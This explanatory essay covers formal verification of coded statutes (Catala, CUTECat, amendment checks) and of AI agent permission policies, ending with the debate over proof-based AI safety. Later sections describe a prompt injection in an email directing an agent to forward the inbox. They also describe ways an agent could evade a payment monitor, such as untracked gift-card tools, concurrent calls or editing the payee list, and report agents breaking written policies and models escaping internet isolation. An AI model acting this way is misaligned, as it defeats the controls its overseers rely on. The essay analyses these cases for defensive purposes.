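Statutes often state a general rule and list the exceptions elsewhere. The program handles this with *negation as failure*, which treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. A person therefore gets citizenship under the general rule unless the program can prove that an exception applies.

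With negation as failure, adding a rule can remove conclusions. In a citizenship statute, a new way to qualify can only add citizens, a new exception can only remove them, and an exception to that exception can restore them. An amendment that redefines a term used in both a general rule and an exception may add some citizens and remove others.

The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Under negation as failure, a program would treat unknown parents as parents who don't qualify and deny the child citizenship, the opposite of the provision's purpose. Sergot and colleagues therefore let the exception apply only if both parents are known and neither qualifies. This exposed a gap in the Act, which has no provision for cases where someone identifies the parents years later and neither qualifies. The program withdraws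 the child's citizenship in those cases.

For open-textured terms such as "good character", the program returns a qualified answer: Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

Amending the program was sometimes hard. The team first wrote "P is a parent of X" without a date. Then they reached a section under which a child born outside marriage becomes legitimate if the parents marry later, so a man can become the legal father years after the birth. They had to add a date to every rule that mentioned a parent. Sergot and colleagues write that the ease of a change was "largely a matter of luck", depending on which terms they had chosen at the start.

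### Catala keeps the code next to the law

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language meant to make it easier to find the code that must change when a statute is amended. One of its examples is Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts profit from selling one's main home. The first paragraph grants the exemption, the next caps it at $250,000, another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and a later one withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years. Programmers usually test for special cases first and put the general case last, so they would have to reorder these rules. If one paragraph were then amended, someone would have to work out which parts of the code were affected.

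In Catala, the code for each paragraph of a statute is written directly below the paragraph's text, and the compiler combines the general case with its exceptions. Merigoux and colleagues proved the core steps of this compilation correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof doesn't cover whether the code matches the law. Lawyers and programmers have to judge that by reading the two together.

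A value such as a tax rate has a general case, which may carry a condition, and a list of exceptions. The program evaluates it as follows:

- If exactly one exception applies, use its value.
- If no exception applies and the general condition is true, use the general value.
- If no exception applies and the general condition is false, return "empty", which means that the law has a gap.
- If two or more exceptions apply, return "conflict", even if they give the same value.

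The drafters can rank exceptions to prevent a conflict. If unranked exceptions conflict, the program stops with an error, whereas an ordinary program would apply whichever one the programmer put first.

### Generating the test cases

Public administrations usually test such software on cases that officials write by hand, but these cases can easily miss a rare combination. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) describes a tool that generates cases automatically. Its small example has a general tax rate of 20%, a rate of 10% for incomes up to $10,000 and a rate of 15% for families with at least three children.

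The tool first runs the program on an arbitrary case, here no income and no children, and records the conditions that determined the result: the income is at most $10,000, and there are fewer than three children. It then reverses the last condition and asks a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, for a case that fits. It repeats this until it has tried every possible combination of conditions. Four cases are enough here:

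| Income | Children | Exceptions that apply | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | Low income | 10% |
| $0 | 3 | Low income, large family | Conflict |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | None | 20% |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | Large family | 15% |

The method suits statutes of this kind because they contain no loops, so the number of combinations is finite, though it can be very large. The largest Catala program that Goutagny and colleagues tested computes French housing benefits for tenants and has 19,655 lines, including the text of the law. The tool generated 186,390 test cases for it in 6 hours and 37 minutes.

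It found one conflict, which concerns people who rent a single bedroom and share it. The law has one rule for renting a bedroom and another for sharing a flat, and both apply here. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and asked the authorities about it. They considered the case unlikely and gave no interpretation, so the conflict is still in the program.

Goutagny and colleagues tested whether the tool misses errors by making 20 faulty versions of the program, in which they deleted exceptions, duplicated them or reversed conditions. The tool found all 20 faults, in 0.55 seconds on average, and the researchers suggest using it to evaluate planned amendments. But each fault produced a gap or a conflict. An amendment that sets a benefit at 30% instead of 3% produces neither, so the tool would not report it as an error.

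Writing a statute in Catala can also reveal errors in official software. When Merigoux and colleagues did this for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. Such bugs are hard for outsiders to find. The official program for French income tax, for example, had 80,000 lines in a language that only the tax authority used, plus 6,000 lines of C.

### When two years is ambiguous

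CUTECat only partly supports calculations with dates, which can be ambiguous. Under Section 121, a surviving spouse can use the $500,000 cap if the sale takes place no later than two years after the death. Suppose the death was on 29 February 2004. There was no 29 February in 2006. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, report that Java's date library gives 28 February as the end of the two years, while a standard command-line tool gives 1 March. If the spouse sells on 1 March 2006 with a profit of $400,000 and meets the other conditions, the whole profit is tax-free with the 1 March deadline, but $150,000 is taxable with the 28 February deadline.

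Monat and colleagues define three ways to treat a date that doesn't exist: round down to the last day of the month, round up to the first day of the next month, or report an error. A date calculation is ambiguous exactly when the third option reports an error. An ambiguity matters only if it affects the outcome, so their analysis checks whether the rounding direction can change an expression's result. This compares two runs on the same facts, as in the 2-safety hyperproperties of Clarkson and Schneider. The analysis found several ambiguities in the housing-benefit program.

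When a date calculation lands on a day that doesn't exist, a legislature can prescribe which way to round. French civil procedure, for instance, rounds deadlines down, but that rule doesn't extend to other branches of law. Even a prescribed direction may not settle the date, because the result can also depend on when the program rounds. One year and one month after 29 February 2020 is 29 March 2021 if the program rounds up only at the end, but 1 April 2021 if it rounds up after each step.

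### An amendment with four checks

Suppose a tax law has two clauses. Clause 1 sets a rate of 10% for incomes below 20,000 euros, and clause 2 a rate of 5% for incomes above 20,000. The rate applies to the whole income, and incomes are in whole euros. Nobody noticed that an income of exactly 20,000 has no rate. The legislature now wants people who earn between 18,000 and 19,999 to pay 5%, but the drafters only lower the threshold in clause 1:

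```
old(x) = 10% if x < 20000;  5% if x > 20000;  otherwise none
new(x) = 10% if x < 18000;  5% if x > 20000;  otherwise none

gap:      find x >= 0 such that new(x) = none
changed:  find x >= 0 such that old(x) != new(x)
```

A constraint solver returns either an example that satisfies the query or a proof that there is none. To get the full range, the drafters can ask for the smallest and largest solutions and then confirm that every value in between is also a solution. The gap covers the 2,001 incomes from 18,000 to 20,000 inclusive, but the amendment changed the result only for incomes from 18,000 to 19,999. An income of 20,000 already had no rate before the amendment, so a drafter who checks only what changed will miss that older mistake. Running the second query on the tax register instead of on all possible incomes lists the people affected.

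These queries belong to a set of four checks:

1. *No conflict*: no income has two rates.
2. *No gap*: every income has a rate.
3. *No side effects*: nobody outside the intended group gets a different result. Here the intended group is everyone with an income from 18,000 to 19,999.
4. *Policy goal*: for example, earning more never lowers a person's income after tax.

The fourth check also compares two cases, by looking for incomes x and y where x is smaller than y but leaves more after tax. The table shows the results for the amendment and for two attempts to repair it.

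| Version | Conflict | Gap | Side effects | Policy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment as drafted | None | 18,000 to 20,000 | None | Holds where there is a rate |
| Also change clause 2 to "18,000 or more" | None | None | 20,000 | Holds |
| Instead add clause 3: 12% from 18,000 to 20,000 | None | None | 20,000 | Fails |

The amendment as drafted passes the third check because everyone it leaves without a rate either belongs to the intended group or had no rate before. The first repair fails that check because it gives a rate to people who earn exactly 20,000. This side effect is welcome, so the drafters should widen the intended group and run the check again. The second repair closes the gap, but a person who earns 17,999 keeps 16,199.10 after tax, while one who earns 18,000 keeps 15,840.

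If the drafters had lowered only clause 2's threshold, incomes from 18,001 to 19,999 would have had two rates. They could rule out both problems by writing the law as a general case with one exception: "The rate is 5%, but 10% for incomes below 18,000." Every income then has exactly one rate. But if the drafters forget an exception for, say, pensioners, the general rate applies to them and no check for gaps will reveal the omission.

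Cross-references can spread the effects of an amendment to other laws. Suppose another statute pays a benefit of 1,000 euros to everyone "taxed under clause 1". Before the amendment, a person who earned 19,999 had 18,999.10 after tax and benefit, and one who earned 20,001 had 19,000.95, so the higher earner still ended up with more. After the amendment and its first repair, a person who earns 17,999 has 17,199.10, while one who earns 18,000 has only 17,100. The policy goal now fails although the tax law passes all its own checks, and the drafters will notice only if they run the query on both statutes together.

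### Repeal, annulment and retroactive change

The queries so far compare two versions of a law as if each applied to all cases. But an amendment takes effect on a particular date, and lawyers distinguish ways of removing a rule. *Abrogation* usually ends a rule from then on and leaves its past effects in place. *Annulment* removes the rule and all its effects, including past ones.

Governatori and Rotolo's *Changing Legal Systems* illustrates the difference between annulment and abrogation with a 2006 rule that counts anyone earning less than 5,000 euros a year as needy. A second rule lets needy people live in a council house for free. In 2007 the legislature removes the first rule retroactively, lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. Annulment would also remove the right to the house for someone who earned 4,000 euros. If the change is an abrogation, jurists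 may argue that this person keeps the house but doesn't count as needy for the new medical aid. Some effects of the old rule then continue while others stop, and the text of the repeal may not specify which.

In the second part of that work, Governatori and Rotolo represent such changes with two timelines. One consists of the successive versions of the legal system. The other runs inside each version and records when each rule is in force according to that version. In their example, a tax law in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50%, and on 15 February the legislature changes it to 30%. An employee who files a tax return on 20 January faces the 50% rate, but would face 30% by filing after 15 February. A retroactive amendment creates a new version in which the rule was different in the past. Earlier versions stay unchanged, so one can still reconstruct which rule an official had to apply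 in January.

To annul a rule, the program must trace what followed from it. Suppose low income makes a person needy, being needy gives a right to a council house, and living in one gives a right to a parking permit. Disabled people also have a right to the permit. If a court annuls the first rule, the method marks "needy" as annulled, then "house", because it depended on "needy", and then checks "permit". Disabled tenants keep the permit because the disability rule doesn't depend on anything annulled, but other tenants lose it. If the legislature abrogates the first rule instead, all these rights can carry over to the new version.

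Governatori and Rotolo had first tried to avoid timelines by using belief revision, the theory of how to give up a statement while keeping a set of beliefs consistent. One simple method deleted everything that followed from the annulled conclusion, so in this example the disabled tenant would lose the permit too. They concluded that such methods were unsuitable. Rotolo (2010) later softened this view in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, showing that, under some restrictions, a form of belief revision can capture significant aspects of annulment and abrogation.

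A query in any of the four checks therefore needs the date of the events and the date of the version of the law, as well as the facts of the case. After an ordinary repeal, the drafters can limit the search for changed results to events from the repeal onwards and rights that continue from before it. After an annulment, they also have to include past events and every decision that relied on the annulled rule.

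### Who decides what the law means

A common objection is that code fixes one interpretation of a text that allows several, and that courts, not programmers, decide what a statute means. Supporters of coded law largely accept this. Goutagny and colleagues write that translating a law into code is an interpretation and can be wrong, and that lawyers have to resolve the ambiguities it reveals. Merigoux and colleagues limit Catala to laws that describe a calculation and leave little to judgement, such as those on taxes, benefits and pensions.

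They also point out that public administrations already compute taxes and wages with software, so someone has already chosen an interpretation, often in code that neither lawyers nor citizens can read. The consequences can be serious, as in Canada, where more than half of civil servants had problems with their pay after the government introduced the Phoenix payroll system. For laws of this kind, the objection is therefore more a reason to publish the code next to the text and let lawyers review it than to avoid code.

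The objection is stronger for laws that depend on judgement. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, observes in its review of the 1986 program that it asks the user about vague concepts instead of representing them. The program accepts the user's answers without checking them, as a model checker does with its labels. The experiment also did not have to deal with court rulings, because the Act was so new that there were none yet.

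Lawyers can treat a court ruling like an amendment. They change the code, and the query for changed results shows who else the new reading affects. This works well if the court redefines a term for everyone, but a court may decide a single case and leave open how far its reasoning extends. Whoever updates the code then has to choose how broadly to apply the ruling, and a later court may disagree with that choice.

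### Language models as translators

Translating statutes by hand takes time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small trial with a model from January 2024 and four short norms. Three of the four translations at first passed as correct but were wrong. One contained a test that was always true. Another, for a norm about a satellite and the International Space Station, used a distance function that ignores altitude, so it returns zero even when one point is 400 km directly above the other. In a warm-up exercise, the model called a function that doesn't exist, but this error was easy to catch because the code didn't run.

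Four norms are too few to estimate an error rate, and according to the paper, newer models should do better. *Know Your Limits* (2026) measured an error rate for models that translated legal reasoning problems into Python code for a constraint solver. When the code failed, the model got the error message and another chance to fix it. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, produced no invalid final code, but 25.5% of its classifications were still wrong. Other models were much worse at repairing their code.

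The fact that the code runs is therefore weak evidence that the translation is correct, and passing the first two of the four checks adds little to it. A model that writes "below 8,000" in clause 1 and "8,000 or more" in clause 2, where the amendment has 18,000 in both, produces a law without gaps or conflicts. The third check catches this mistake, because people who earn between 8,000 and 17,999 now pay 5% instead of 10% although they are outside the intended group. But the drafters have to define that group themselves. If they let the same model derive it from the amendment, the model may repeat its mistake, and then the check will pass.

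*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language* recommends that models propose translations and that people verify them on test cases with known answers. Drafters can also ask two models for separate translations and use the query for changed results to find cases where the translations give different results. In each of these cases, at least one translation is wrong or the text is ambiguous, so a lawyer can decide a few concrete cases instead of reading all the code. Drafters still need their own test cases because this comparison won't reveal mistakes that both models make.

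## What verification can offer when an AI system's behaviour rules are edited

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as programs that send emails or make payments. People use the word "rules" for three different things about such an agent:

- the policy by which a separate program allows or refuses each tool call;
- the written guidelines that the language model reads, or that its developer trains it to follow;
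- the trained model's actual conduct, as when someone says that an agent "never pays without asking".

A solver can determine exactly what an edit to an enforced policy changes. For written guidelines, it can only check a formal translation of them. Finding out how the trained model behaves after an edit requires testing the model.

### Comparing two versions of an enforced policy

The method comes from cloud computing, where customers write policies on who may read or change their data. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, which Amazon's cloud service AWS uses to analyse such policies. Zelkova turns each policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A policy allows a request if at least one "allow" statement covers it and no "deny" statement does. To compare two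 policies, Zelkova uses an SMT solver, a constraint solver that can handle numbers and text patterns, to search for a request that one policy allows and the other refuses.

In their example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Y allows every request that X allows, so it is at least as permissive as X. It also allows some requests that X refuses, since someone who is neither a student nor a teaching assistant can now read the answers.

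Zelkova compares two policies and reports whether the first is less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. When the first policy is an edited version of the second, these results correspond to tightening, loosening, no change and replacement. The comparison problem is PSPACE-complete, but Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. If the solver runs out of time, Zelkova returns "unknown".

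The 2018 version did not show users a request on which the policies differed. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer AWS policy language whose analysis does. In its example of a to-do-list application, all users may view their own lists, and all except interns may create lists. Suppose a developer merges these rules into one without intending to change what they allow. The solver returns an intern's request to view his own lists, which the old rules allowed and the merged rule refuses. Translating and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Amazon has since chosen Cedar for policies in AgentCore, its platform for agents, according to the title of an AWS post cited in *AutoCedar* (2026).

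Some practitioners doubt that comparing policies requires formal verification. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 conference talk, argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for cloud policies, while AWS maintains that testing sample requests catches only obvious mistakes. A solver is easier to justify for agents, because their policies may change during a task when nobody is there to review them.

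### A payment limit

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices. It may pay up to 500 dollars without approval, and the company raises this to 1,000 dollars for payees on a list:

```
old(r) = r.approved or r.amount <= 500
new(r) = old(r) or (r.amount <= 1000 and r.payee in listed)

added:    find r such that new(r) and not old(r)
removed:  find r such that old(r) and not new(r)
```

The solver can return an unapproved payment of $800 to a listed payee for the first query. The second query has no solution, so the edit only loosens the policy. The company therefore has to recheck its guarantees that something never happens.

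A solver can also count the requests each version allows, which *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a measure of permissiveness. With 100 payees, 20 of them listed, and amounts in whole dollars, the old policy allows 50,000 different payments without approval, and the edit adds 10,000. The count measures the size of the change but not how harmful the new payments could be.

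Suppose the company's goal is that the agent spends at most 1,000 dollars a day without approval. Neither version guarantees this, because both allow three payments of 400 dollars in one day without approval. Comparing the versions doesn't reveal the problem, because the solver checks one request at a time and each payment is legal by itself. Enforcing the limit requires a memory of earlier payments, as in the norms represented by finite-state machines. The program that enforces the policy can keep a running total of the day's unapproved payments and refuse any that would take the total above 1,000 dollars.

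| Unapproved payments in one day | Old policy | Edited policy | Edited policy with daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of $800 to a listed payee | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| One of $800 to another payee | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Three of $400 | All allowed | All allowed | Third refused |
| Two of $800 to listed payees | Both refused | Both allowed | Second refused |

The proof that the daily total works is by induction. The total is zero at the start of the day, and no allowed payment takes it above 1,000, so it stays within the limit after any number of payments. The proof doesn't use the limit on single payments, so with the daily total in place, the company could raise that limit without proving the daily guarantee again.

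*Tether* (2026) produces proofs of this kind for agent policies. The user states a goal, a language model tries to write a proof by induction over the agent's sequence of actions, and the proof assistant Lean checks the result. A mistake by the language model can make the attempt fail, but Lean won't accept an incorrect proof. The policy in *Tether*'s experiments has 24 rules and many exceptions, so a person checking it by hand could easily overlook an error.

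### Permissions that run out

When a policy has memory, widening a permission can block something the policy used to allow. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent may delete objects A and B once each. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. For each call, the monitor uses the first permission that fits and has uses left.

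Suppose someone widens the first permission to "one deletion of A or B". Deleting A now uses up the first permission and leaves none for B, so the edit blocks a legitimate task. It also allows an unwanted one, because the agent can delete A twice, once under each permission. This is consistent with the results on loosening, which require every old path to remain legal, because the sequence "delete A, then delete B" is no longer legal.

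A better way of choosing which permission to use can't always solve the problem. Suppose one permission covers deleting A or B, and another covers deleting A or C. When the agent deletes A, the monitor has to use up one of them before it is clear whether the agent will next need permission for B or C.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues show that an edit preserves all old sequences by using a simulation between the counters of the old and new permissions. Whenever the old permissions allow a call, the new ones must allow it too, and the resulting counters must again match. Raising a quota or adding a permission at the end of the list always meets this condition.

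The researchers tested their checks on 51 edits. The checks certified all 21 that preserved every old sequence and none of the other 30. But the researchers wrote these edits themselves, and 24 are the possible orderings of a single policy's four permissions, so this doesn't show how the checks would perform on typical edits. They also certified a real change, in which an open-source application raised its agent's message quota from five to ten. The application refunds the quota when a message fails, but their model doesn't, so the certificate covers only successful messages.

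A certified edit can still be unsafe. In another of their examples, an agent may send a report to Alice only once. Raising the quota to two still allows every sequence of actions that was allowed before, but it also lets the agent send the report a second time, which breaks this rule.

### Edits while the agent is working

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each task and revise it as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, a messaging service, so the agent needs permission to read emails and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the language model revises the policy to allow messages only to that name. But one of the emails contains a prompt injection, an attacker's instruction to forward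 the whole inbox to a stranger, which may lead the language model to add a permission to send emails.

An SMT solver checks whether each revision would allow any tool call that the previous policy refused. If so, the revision needs approval; otherwise it takes effect immediately. The set of allowed calls therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker has fooled the language model.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. But the system approved every expansion automatically in this test, so the approval requirement contributed nothing to the result. A policy written at the start and never revised already lowered the share to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no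 attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to check.

*ActGov* (2026) adds a check against fixed goals that people specified in advance. A language model proposes new versions of a policy, and a version takes effect only if the solver finds no violation of those goals.

Organisations can also set different approval rules for loosening and tightening a policy. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that two people must sign before a policy becomes more permissive, while one person may restrict it immediately, on the grounds that refusing a request creates no new security risk. This fits the preservation results for safety, but a restriction can still remove an option that someone relied on. For example, if an agent has booked a flight intending to cancel it within a day, revoking the cancellation tool leaves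 the customer with the ticket.

Before an agent starts, *Soteria* (2026) verifies that the agent's plan can't reach such a dead end, that every tool call meets the tool's requirements and that every possible run obeys the policy. If someone restricts the policy during the run, the rest of the plan needs a new check.

The new policy also has to reach the agent. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents that acted on a stored copy of an old policy violated the current one in 120 of 240 evaluations, compared with 1 of 240 when they reread the policy first. The 50% rate partly reflects the test design, in which the current policy authorised the action in half of the cases. It doesn't estimate how often deployed agents act on outdated rules.

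### Written guidelines

Guidelines for language models are usually written in prose, and terms such as "harmful" or "reasonable" are as open-textured in them as in statutes. But a modeller can formalise the more definite sentences. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate an agent's instructions and policy documents into the policy language Cedar. A deterministic check then tests for syntax errors and for contradictions that would make the policies impossible to satisfy. A second, "soft" check assesses whether the translation reflects the spirit of the original.

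As with statutes, a translation without contradictions can still be wrong. Suppose the guideline is "You may pay routine invoices of up to 1,000 dollars without asking", and the translation replaces "routine" with "from a listed payee". If a listed payee that normally charges 50 dollars sends a bill for 900, the translation allows the payment, although the guideline's writer probably wouldn't call the bill routine. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, points out that an enforcement program with no judgement will execute such defects exactly as written.

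A missing rule also has different effects in the two versions. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, but a language model that reads the prose has no such default and may carry out the request.

After an edit, the company can translate the old and new guidelines and ask a solver for requests on which they differ. If the solver finds a difference unrelated to the edited sentence, the translator may have rendered an unchanged sentence differently. Reusing the old translations of unchanged sentences avoids this. Someone still has to judge whether the remaining differences are intended, and language models may be more useful for helping with that than as translators. *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (2025) found significant obstacles to having language models write policies, but promising results when they were combined with symbolic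 methods to summarise what an existing policy allows.

### The trained model's conduct

Suppose no program enforces the payment limit, and the company changes the agent's instructions from "pay up to 500 dollars without asking" to "pay up to 300 dollars without asking". The language model can still produce a call to pay 400 dollars, and the payment tool will still carry it out, so the stricter wording removes no transition from the system. The preservation results don't apply, because they assume that the agent's paths after the edit are a subset of its earlier ones. The new wording might also change behaviour it doesn't mention, for example by making the agent ask for approval before it gives refunds.

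Tests show that written policies alone can be weak constraints. *NOMOS* reports that an unprotected agent using a 26-billion-parameter model violated the written policy in 36.8% of the tool calls that changed something, even under the more permissive of two readings of one clause. Such an agent can complete its task while breaking the policy, so a test that checks only whether the customer got what they wanted would miss the violation.

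The results also depend on the model. Shi and colleagues found that, without any extra defence, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against agents based on GPT-4o and 6.8% against agents based on Claude Sonnet 4. Both are older models, but the difference shows why a company should repeat its tests when it changes the model, even if the guidelines stay the same.

To test an edit, the company can run the same cases before and after it, including cases that the edit shouldn't affect. If the edited agent makes no forbidden payment in 300 independent test cases, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. An agent that handles 1,000 payments a week could still make nearly ten forbidden ones in that time. The 1% bound holds only for cases like those in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

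An enforced policy reduces dependence on the model's conduct because it can block the 400-dollar payment whatever the model decides. But it governs only tool calls. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that change only what the agent writes and attacks that stay within its permissions, such as tricking it into preferring the attacker's product over other valid options.

### Steps that the environment model omits

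A proof about an enforced policy covers only the steps included in its model of the environment. The proof of the daily limit assumed that every payment goes through the monitor, one at a time. If the agent can also buy gift cards with a tool that nobody classified as a payment tool, it can spend more than 1,000 dollars without breaking the rule. It can also do so if the monitor checks two 600-dollar payments at the same time, before adding either to the total.

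The list of payees is another weak point. An agent with a tool for editing the list can add a stranger and then pay that stranger 800 dollars. Under the old policy, being on the list made no difference to payments, so the policy change has made a previously harmless tool dangerous. The solver's comparison doesn't reveal this because it covers only single requests, and an earlier call might have changed the list.

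Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues state that their proofs assume the monitor handles one call at a time, all relevant actions pass through it, and tools have only their declared effects. In one experiment, they registered a tool with fewer effects than it had, and the monitor let through an undeclared deletion. The assumption of isolation can also fail. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

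### How far can proof-based assurance go?

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees from tool calls to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches that combine three components. A world model describes the system's environment, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification under that world model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

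The world model should cover every future effect that matters for the specification, by over-approximation if feasible. An over-approximation may include events that can't happen, but it includes every event that can, so guarantees about all paths carry over to the real system, as with simulation. But if the model includes too many impossible events, some will violate the specification, and the verifier can't prove anything useful.

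In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a tool that extracts the algorithm a trained system has learned and rewrites it as a Python program. His group then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. He calls this a toy example, but takes it as evidence that proofs about learned behaviour are possible. He also argues that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids selling drugs without them.

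Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would lack accurate enough data about starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biological modelling some proposals need is "wildly past the state of the art". He favours using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't consider this a substitute for work on AI safety.

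Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can refer to probabilities of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model need not be complete, as long as it is detailed enough for the specification. These replies answer the objection that certainty is impossible, but only part of the objection about modelling, because a probability calculated from a world model can be wrong if the model omits a way to cause harm.

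The dispute continued in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a co-author's defence of the proposal. One critic called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and said that monitoring a system at run time would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection to monitoring is mistaken if the guarantee depends on a world model, because monitoring can reveal when the world departs from the model. In another comment, someone asked how human psychology could be over-approximated.

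The work on agent policies in 2025 and 2026 avoids much of this difficulty by proving less. Shi and colleagues treat the agent as a black box, and Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues allow for an agent that deliberately proposes forbidden calls. In effect, they over-approximate the language model by assuming that it might attempt any tool call at any time. This requires no theory of how the model works internally, and it is precise enough to prove that unapproved payments stay below 1,000 dollars a day. But it can't prove that an email the policy allows won't deceive its reader, because that would require a model of the reader, which none of these systems has.
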